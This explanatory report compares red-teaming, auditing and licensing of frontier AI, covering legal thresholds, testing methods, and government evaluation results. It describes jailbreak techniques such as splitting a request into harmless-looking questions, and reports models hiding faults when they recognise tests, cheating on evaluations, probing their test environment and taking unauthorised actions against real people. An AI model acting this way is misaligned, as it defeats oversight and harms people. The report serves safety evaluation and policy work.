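# Red-teaming, third-party auditing and licensing of frontier AI: what each can catch and how mature each is

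## Three tools, the questions they answer and how to judge their maturity

Red-teaming, third-party auditing and licensing are ways of checking the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. They serve different purposes and need different institutions. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find out how it fails. In an audit, independent reviewers examine a company's systems, records and staff to determine whether its statements about safety are true and its practices good enough. Under licensing, a company needs permission from a public authority before it may train, use or release a model.

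### Frontier models and the legal thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that trails the best in the world by no more than a year on a broad set of capability tests. A model can therefore drop out of the frontier without being changed. The developer is the company that trains the model, whether or not it has released it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also counts companies that substantially extend an existing model as developers, for instance by training it further, but not firms that only build products on top of one.

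Legislators have preferred to set thresholds by computation, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law, reproduced in the AGORA legislation database as *California SB 53* (2025), sets its threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counted over the whole of training, including later rounds of adjustment. A company that trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same two figures. The revenue figure is partly the result of bargaining. A California State Assembly committee analysis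 lists its increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and classes it as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The classification does not depend on revenue. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold.

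Computation is only a stand-in for capability, but a company can calculate it before training starts, whereas capability can't be tested until the model exists. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider this kind of predictability when it recommends changes to the definitions each year. The drawback is that the threshold stays fixed as the technology advances. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If that forecast holds, the EU's class will include many models that are more than a year behind the best.

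### What the developer knows

A developer can observe a model's training, examine versions it will never release, and keep the results of every test it ran, including those it chose not to publish. An outsider usually has only the public product and whatever the company has written about it. Brundage and colleagues point out that published results rarely give the precise conditions of a test, and that a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could itself help them do so. Brundage and colleagues also expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where outsiders cannot test them.

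Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they are still poor at predicting what those models will do in the world. They also have a commercial interest in what their assessments find. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time, and they cite research on close-knit teams whose members stop voicing doubts. Outside assessors may have no such interest, but they often lack the access to see much. Combining a developer's access with an outsider's independence is a problem for all three tools.

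### Safety frameworks

Much of the checking starts from a safety framework, a document in which the developer publicly states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Typically, the company commits that if tests show a model has reached a given capability threshold, it will not release the model until certain protections are in place. The largest developers began publishing these documents voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state bills, European rules and industry schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all nine require a framework.

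California's version requires a large frontier developer to describe, among other things, how it sets its capability thresholds, what protections it applies, how it reviews both before release or extensive internal use, how it involves third parties, and how it prevents outsiders and its own staff from tampering with the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model). These descriptions concern "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

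Under the law, each company sets its own thresholds and must then keep to them. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a separate clause forbids materially false statements about compliance. These rules give an outside checker something definite to check, but they also allow a company to comply fully with a weak framework.

### Who acts, on what, when and with what power

Red-teaming is used to find out what can go wrong. It is a kind of evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or refuses to do, in which the testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous capabilities, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers and checking who holds an account. The testers may be the developer's employees, hired specialists or government staff. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the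 US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this work has found safety problems that developers then addressed. Much red-teaming takes place in the weeks before a release, though it can also happen later. The developer decides what to do about a red team's findings, even where the law requires the testing, as EU law does for models with systemic risk.

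An audit checks whether a developer's claims are true and its practices adequate. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming a specific statement, such as how much computation went into a training run. Evaluation requires a standard for judging whether a practice is adequate. The audit covers the whole company, including its hardware, its decision-making and the models it never releases. Audits can recur at fixed intervals or follow a major release or an accident. The auditor produces an opinion, which has consequences only if customers, insurers, regulators or the company's board act on it. How much confidence the opinion deserves depends largely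 on the auditor's access, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express that confidence.

Under licensing, a public authority decides in advance whether an activity may go ahead. The licence can cover a training run, a finished model or the company itself, and if the authority refuses it, the activity is unlawful. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS.

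Two existing rules could be mistaken for licensing. Under the New York State Senate's text of the Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The Act lists names, addresses, owners and contacts for the statement, so this is registration, and no official has to judge whether the model is safe. In the EU, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can therefore stop a model, but it has to act first, whereas a licence would make the developer wait for approval. Developers may also hold back a model until a government consents, even though no statute requires it, which is called de facto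 licensing.

Three related instruments often appear in the same laws. Transparency duties require a developer to publish an account of its models and practices, whether or not anyone checks it. Incident reporting applies only after something has gone wrong, and California normally gives developers 15 days to tell the state. Liability makes a developer pay afterwards, though not always to the victims. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for each later one, but the Act doesn't let private parties sue under it.

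### An invented example

Suppose a company called Norrland is about to release a model called N5. Once a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, Norrland's safety framework permits its release only if the safeguards withstand expert attackers and the company's safety board has approved the test results. N5 has reached that level, and Norrland announces that its safeguards block help with cyberattacks.

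Six security specialists test the model for two weeks. It refuses when they ask for help directly. One of them then breaks an attack into eleven harmless-looking programming questions, sends them from different accounts and assembles the answers into a working intrusion tool. This method succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts. Norrland's claim is therefore false as stated, and the company now knows one reason why. Norrland still doesn't know how many other bypasses the team missed, and the red team cannot make the company fix this one.

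Norrland builds a filter that links related accounts and says the problem is solved. An auditor reads the red team's unedited report and reruns the attack on every version that customers will receive. She finds that the filter works on the public website but hasn't been switched on for the interface that business customers use. She also asks for the safety board's minutes, which show that the board approved N5 four days before the red team reported, in breach of Norrland's own framework. Whether the framework asked for enough is harder to judge, because she needs an outside standard to compare it with.

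Of the three, only the licensing authority can keep N5 off the market. After reading both reports, it might refuse a licence, grant one on condition that the filter covers every customer, or grant one outright if it judged that rival models already give the same help and a delay would add little safety. Any of these decisions would be a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, which testers and auditors have no mandate to make. But the authority has discovered nothing itself, so if the red team had been careless and the auditor too trusting, it would have licensed N5 in good faith. Without a licensing law, Norrland would decide for itself whether to release N5.

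### Five counts of maturity

Maturity here means how developed a tool's use on frontier AI is, so the long history of auditing in finance or licensing in medicine does not count. We rate each tool on five criteria: the method for doing the work, the institutions that do it, the legal force behind it, its adoption by developers, and the evidence that it has an effect. Each criterion has three possible ratings, and a tool gets the highest one whose test it fully meets.

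| Count | Proposed | Piloted | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Written descriptions exist, but nobody has applied them to a frontier model or developer | Practitioners have applied a method, each team largely in its own way | Different teams follow a shared procedure and reach comparable results |
| Institutions | No body has the job | At least one body does the work, for some developers or on temporary terms | Standing bodies can cover all frontier developers, and someone checks the quality of their work |
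| Legal force | Only bills, recommendations or voluntary pledges exist | A legislature has enacted a requirement, but it is not yet in force or covers only part of the market | Requirements are in force in the main jurisdictions, with penalties for a breach |
| Adoption | No frontier developer has gone through it | At least one has, for some models or on some occasions | Most go through it at every major release or at fixed intervals |
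| Evidence of effect | The case rests on argument and on other industries | Documented cases show a developer changing something as a result | Repeated independent studies show fewer of the failures that the tool targets |

Adding up the five ratings would be misleading, because tools with different problems can get the same total. A tool with a well-developed method but no law behind it might average out at "piloted", and so might one that the law requires but nobody yet knows how to do properly. The first needs legislation, while the second needs several years of research. There is also no reason to think that a step up in legal force is worth the same as a step up in method. Strength on one count may not make up for weakness on another. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise if its quality standards are poor, and a legal duty to buy audits would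 not prevent that.

A tool can gain legal force before it is widely adopted, or be widely adopted before any law requires it. Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed the state's Act on 6 July 2026, but the requirement takes effect only on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The major developers, by contrast, had adopted safety frameworks before California made them compulsory. Evidence of effect has its own row because a tool could earn "routine" for its method, institutions, legal force and adoption and still catch very little.

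## How red-teaming of a frontier model is done

People use "red-teaming" to mean four different tests, which catch different problems. A red team may measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, how it tends to behave when nobody is attacking it, or how much it helps people who want to do harm. A developer who says experts "red-teamed" a model could mean any of these.

### Four objects of testing

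Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could do serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network, if nothing restrained it. Testers give the model tasks and count how many it completes. They prefer a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task.

To test safeguards, red-teamers assume that the model has the capability and try to reach it through the product's defences. They look for a bypass, which is a way of asking that gets the help the developer intended to block. Norrland's six specialists, in the invented example, were doing this.

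Researchers also test a model's propensity, meaning its tendency to misbehave. Even without an attacker, a model might deceive its user, cheat on a task or take unauthorised steps. Capability tests can't show whether it will misbehave, since a model may be able to sabotage a project and never do so. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an April 2026 exercise on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Such a test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that a model able to recognise a test may understate its abilities or conceal its faults. They consider this a major practical obstacle to safety testing.

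Uplift studies measure how much a model would help bad actors carry out a harmful task. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* uses existing tools, such as internet search, as the baseline. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only the usual tools, then give both groups a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Such a trial can reveal practical help to beginners that would not show up in any exam question, or show that a model with excellent exam scores makes little difference in a laboratory. These trials are rare because they are slow and expensive and can themselves pose security risks (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

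Specialists use the term "red-teaming" in different ways. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from the testing bodies of nine countries and the EU, uses it to mean testing safeguards and has separate entries for propensity and uplift. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses it more broadly, to include open-ended exploration of what a new model can do.

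### An exercise from start to finish

Red-teaming begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what skill and resources, and what harm would follow. For tests of safeguards, UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) recommends that developers also state what the safeguards must achieve, which they can derive from their own rules. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer then specifies which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member developers, emphasizes sophisticated attackers when few people can use a model. When a model is widely available, testers must also consider what unskilled users could achieve by persistence.

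The plan should also define what counts as a pass. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for red teams, including how much risk is acceptable and what would count as success. If nobody answers these before testing, a developer can see 14 of 20 attacks succeed and then decide that the result was good enough.

Next, the developer chooses which version of the model to hand over. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testing an early version without safeguards shows the underlying risk, but that version may be awkward to use and the findings can be out of date by release. A late version with safeguards is closer to the product, though it may still lack the monitoring and account enforcement that customers will face. Only the released product has all of these protections, and by then the public can already use it.

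Access also varies in depth. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

- Black-box access lets testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words.
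- White-box access opens the whole system, including its internal activity, and lets testers retrain it.

Testers who have only the public interface may mistake a model's refusal for inability, and request limits may leave them with too few trials. Deeper access means they miss fewer dangerous capabilities, but it exposes more of the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which cover both access to the model and information about training, safeguards and the company's own tests. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for cases such as when the release decision depends on the result. These access levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels proposed for audits.

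The choice of testers depends on the threat model. Ahmad and colleagues report that for GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Testers then receive instructions, which may be open-ended to discover new risks or may prescribe particular attacks to check a known one.

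Before measuring a capability, testers must find out how to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They reword the task, supply tools, allow more attempts and give the model more computation. UK AISI has shown that raising the usual cap on computation changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators often understate the danger by allowing fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. But evaluators who tune their method too closely to the test questions will get a score that overstates what the model can do elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

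For each finding, a tester normally records the request, the answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reason for it. Large test runs need automatic scoring, usually by another language model. The Network recommends checking a representative sample of those scores against human judgements. A score can also be wrong because the model cheated. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to read the record of what a model did as well as count its successes.

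The developer needs the full report, including the attacks that worked. The public usually gets less. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose which versions the team tested and when, the topics it covered, the testers' backgrounds, and some examples that influenced decisions.

After a fix, testers should repeat the original attack and try variations on it, since a filter that blocks one wording may miss another. They should also send ordinary requests, because a fix can make a model refuse harmless ones. Feffer and colleagues mention models that declined to explain how to buy a can of Coke. Testers can then add successful attacks to a set of automated tests for later versions. UK AISI advises developers to retest regularly even when the model has not changed, because attackers keep developing new methods.

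### Human experts, automated attackers and public bounties

Human experts can recognise a harm that nobody listed in advance, and a biologist can tell whether a plausible answer would work in practice. But there are few such experts, their time is expensive, and what they find depends on their skill and interests. Two of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, on GPT-4 and Claude 2, lasted six or seven months before release.

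An automated attack typically uses three models. An attacker model writes a request, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The attacker can then use the score to write a better request. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes this arrangement and notes that newer models make better judges. The method can try far more wordings than people can, and in February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that produces all-purpose bypasses against the best-defended systems. The judge is the method's weak point. If it cannot recognise a type of harm, it will not score answers containing that harm as successful attacks, and the harm will be missing from the final report.

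In a bounty program, a developer pays members of the public for each bypass of its safeguards that it can confirm. This attracts people with unusual ideas and a financial reason to persist, who probably resemble real attackers more closely than a hired team does. But participants favor easy targets. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because the model produced it readily, which left harder attacks untested. A developer can partly correct for this by paying only for a specified, difficult target. Bounties are better suited to testing safeguards than dangerous capabilities, because testing capabilities would require giving strangers a model without its safeguards.

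The methods work best together. Ahmad and colleagues describe a sequence in which people find the first examples by hand and a model then generates many variations. A public bounty can follow, and experts can examine the submissions.

### What a clean result shows

A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable to it. Similarly, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a completed task establishes a lower bound on the model's capability. Failure to find a problem is much weaker evidence that none exists, though under certain conditions it is possible to say how weak.

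Suppose that a safeguard fails with the same unknown probability *p* on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. The bound is 1 per cent after 300 clean trials and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. If users made a million such attempts, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures.

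Even this modest assurance holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests that the safeguard will meet later. If the 300 requests are rewordings of ten basic ideas, testers may learn little more from them than from ten independent trials, and the exact bound for ten clean trials is about 26 per cent. N5, Norrland's model, refused direct requests for help with an attack. Three hundred such refusals would have put the bound at 1 per cent, yet splitting the job into harmless-looking questions worked 14 times out of 20.

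An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption altogether. If there are 10,000 ways of phrasing a forbidden request and 20 of them always work, a phrasing picked at random works 0.2 per cent of the time. A tester who tries 300 at random has a better than even chance of finding none that work, and would then correctly report an upper bound of 1 per cent. An attacker working through the list without repeats will need about 480 attempts on average to find one that works, and fewer if the refusals contain clues. After that, the attacker and anyone else who learns the phrasing can use it and succeed every time.

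The 3/*n* rule is therefore suitable for estimating accidental failures in ordinary use if testers sample realistic requests. For deliberate attacks, it is more useful to know how many skilled people tried, for how long, with what access, and whether they could learn from each refusal. The Frontier Model Forum says a common fault in safety arguments is to treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. It also accepts that the most dangerous methods may be discovered only after release, when many different people start probing the system.

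### The charge of "security theater"

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues, who reviewed 104 research papers as well as the six exercises, argue that red-teaming comes close to this when companies or officials offer it as the answer to every concern about AI. They reason that its scope is vague, that it has no agreed standard, and that nobody has a duty to act on the findings. Red-teaming with those defects can reassure a regulator regardless of the results.

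Feffer and colleagues' main example of poorly defined scope is the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which mentions red-teaming eight times but leaves open which faults testers should find, who should take part and how they should report. Most of the company exercises also had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. A team that looks only for listed risks won't discover unlisted ones, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is a good reason to use open-ended testing to discover risks, but it doesn't justify presenting the results as proof that a model is safe.

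*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the scope is also too narrow because most teams attack a model on its own and neglect the surrounding system of users, software and institutions, where many failures arise. UK AISI reported in February 2026 that the international network agreed that whole systems need to be evaluated but had not settled how to do it.

The papers followed no standard method. People attacked by hand in 20 of them and with help from AI in 42, while 14 used an automatic search and 28 targeted a particular weak point. The researchers also disagreed about how powerful an attacker to assume. Guides published since then address part of this criticism. UK AISI's 2025 principles give developers a template and a common sequence for testing safeguards, from stating the requirements to deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. The Network's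 July 2026 guide, which reflects wider agreement, recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they begin, score all models by the same criteria, document elicitation and check automatic graders against people.

But the Network's guide covers automated evaluations, mostly of capability. It explicitly excludes red-teaming of safeguards, propensity tests and uplift studies, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still found that the lack of technical standards for capability evaluations made assessors' results hard to compare, and the 2026 *Systematic Review* describes red-teaming of generative AI as fragmented. The premise is now only partly true for capability tests, but it still largely holds for attacks on safeguards.

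The complaint about action is the most serious of the three. All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to withhold a model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the problems. In one case from the research literature, researchers told OpenAI about an attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data, then published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI changed ChatGPT to resist the attack only after they had published. A company's written policy can also be weak on follow-up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also trains models, 10 per cent for its mechanism for incorporating red-team findings. NVIDIA's framework provided for risks specified in advance, but it did not require fresh analysis of the other areas that a newly discovered risk might affect.

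The absence of blocked releases does not prove that testing was for show, because a company that repairs a fault and then releases the model may have acted correctly. The six cases also date from 2023 or earlier and come from public accounts, as Feffer and colleagues concede. The law has changed a little since then. If a large developer's safety framework allows release only when the safeguards pass a test, ignoring a failed test would now breach California's law, though the developer still writes that condition. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses a model safety case, a structured argument from test results to a conclusion about whether a system is safe enough. A decision-maker can accept or reject that argument but is not obliged to do either.

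The argument therefore succeeds against using red-teaming as a general certificate of safety. It is much weaker against a well-specified exercise whose findings lead to repairs, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be doing such work effectively in private.

### What red-teaming needs from institutions

Testers need early access to the version the developer intends to release and, for capability tests, to one without safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what this means.

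Outside evaluators also need time before release. They typically get days rather than weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues, and UK AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run a prepared set of tests, but leaves little time to design new ones, find errors in them and run them again. Developers object that longer testing occupies their staff and can delay a release.

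Expert testers are scarce because the work requires both skill in attacking models and knowledge of the field being tested. Ziosi and colleagues find that only a handful of well-funded organisations can do rigorous external evaluations. Some weapons-related questions require classified knowledge, so government bodies can run tests that private testers cannot easily run.

A secure test environment has to contain models that can use tools and act over a network. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that, despite precautions, an agent in its test environment had worked out the organisation's name and inferred the identity of a human operator. UK AISI later tightened its security after agents in a cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

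Legal protection matters most for testers the developer did not invite. Trying to defeat a product's safeguards may breach its terms of use, and OpenAI responded to the training-data attack partly by prohibiting such attacks in its terms. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. How to enforce such a promise remains unresolved. Invited testers have a contract, but the developer may be able to stop them from publishing bad results. Some researchers have therefore proposed a legal right to publish critical findings.

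Finally, someone with authority over the release must be required to respond to the findings. Feffer and colleagues observe that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a model be blocked, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to block the release. A binding procedure would name the person responsible, require a written answer to every serious finding and prevent release until the testers had checked the fix. Developers can adopt such a procedure voluntarily, but only an outside authority can stop them from waiving it when a launch date approaches.

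## What red-teaming has found, missed and caused

Red-teaming of frontier models began with a voluntary promise in July 2023, when seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would put new models through internal and external security testing before release. UK AISI began testing that November. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* lists Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Meta, as having agreed by May 2026 to give CAISI early access to their models.

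### Government testers and their access

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from elsewhere in government can take part, in classified settings if necessary.

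CAISI has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware noted, and its leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns left after four days as director, reportedly because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. By October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Staff who answer to the people in charge of promoting American AI may find it harder to report problems with an American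 model.

UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems by late 2025, but it too depends on developers' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. UK AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1.

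Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which reported that a British official had confirmed the request. By 12 October the administration had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Within a few weeks, UK AISI's early access to the most important models had come into doubt and apparently returned, without any change in the law.

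### What the public gets to read, and when

Developers publish most of their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes how the company tested it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It reported in the model's card that it had retried the jailbreaks (bypasses) found in earlier testing and had run new automated attacks. The card also covers work by outsiders. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* names two of them, UK AISI and Apollo.

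The software-security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out unfavourable independent findings that appear in the card.

UK AISI publishes some results itself. For a long time it named few models, and Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations when the institute had tested 22 systems. In 2026 UK AISI published separate accounts of several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Such accounts can come too late to influence a release. UK AISI's post on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. UK AISI also tested a pre-release version of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but published its findings two weeks after the public launch, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın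 yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

The American arrangements are harder for outsiders to follow. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

### Every tested system had a universal jailbreak

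UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing to late 2025, contains the best long-run evidence on safeguards. The institute's specialists pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request. They found one in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

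The effort required varied widely. UK AISI compared two systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Seven hours is still only a working day for a specialist, though UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

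The results for these two systems come from the best-defended area of misuse, so the improvement may not extend to others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reported jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. Systems with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can cheaply remove an open system's training to refuse, and the developer can't fix copies that have already been downloaded.

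More capable models were not reliably better defended. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences. This is encouraging because it means a company can improve a weak safeguard by working on it.

The figures measure whether a model complied with a harmful request, not whether a novice could use the answer to do harm. Because the comparison covers only two unnamed systems, it can't show how fast the industry as a whole is improving. But every system tested could be broken, so a developer should plan for what happens after someone bypasses its safeguards.

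### What models add to a novice's abilities in biology

UK AISI tested whether dangerous knowledge would help beginners by asking people without a scientific background to write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Some used frontier models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

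Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 out of 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, their odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or about 54 successes out of 100 with a model. If only 2 out of 100 succeeded with the internet alone, the same ratio would imply about 9 out of 100 with a model.

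A protocol is feasible on UK AISI's ten-point scale if it scores at least 5, which means no essential component is missing. Researchers confirmed in a laboratory that some highly rated protocols worked, which supports the scale. But a beginner who can write a workable protocol may still spill the sample or misread the result.

UK AISI therefore also ran internal laboratory studies, in which novices with access to a model succeeded at some hard tasks. Those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence than the protocol result, because diligent participants may ask more questions and also work more carefully. However, the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than human experts on questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

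### Network attacks and tests that models outgrow

Testers can watch a model attempt an entire cyberattack on its own in a cyber range, a simulated network of computers. UK AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and that GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10. A later version of Mythos reportedly completed it in 6 of 10, although Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* had not confirmed that figure against the original source.

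Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. At 95 per cent confidence, three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and two successes with a rate between about 3 and 56 per cent. It is more informative that models finished at all, because in UK AISI's tests up to late 2025, models had low success rates on even the second and third of nine stages in one of its ranges.

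Real companies also defend themselves, but UK AISI noted that its ranges at that time had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

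Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research. Its corporate, management and research networks are separate, its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software monitors individual machines for attacks. The designers did not deliberately include a route for attackers. A model starts without login credentials and has to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research network.

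On 1 December 2026 UK AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

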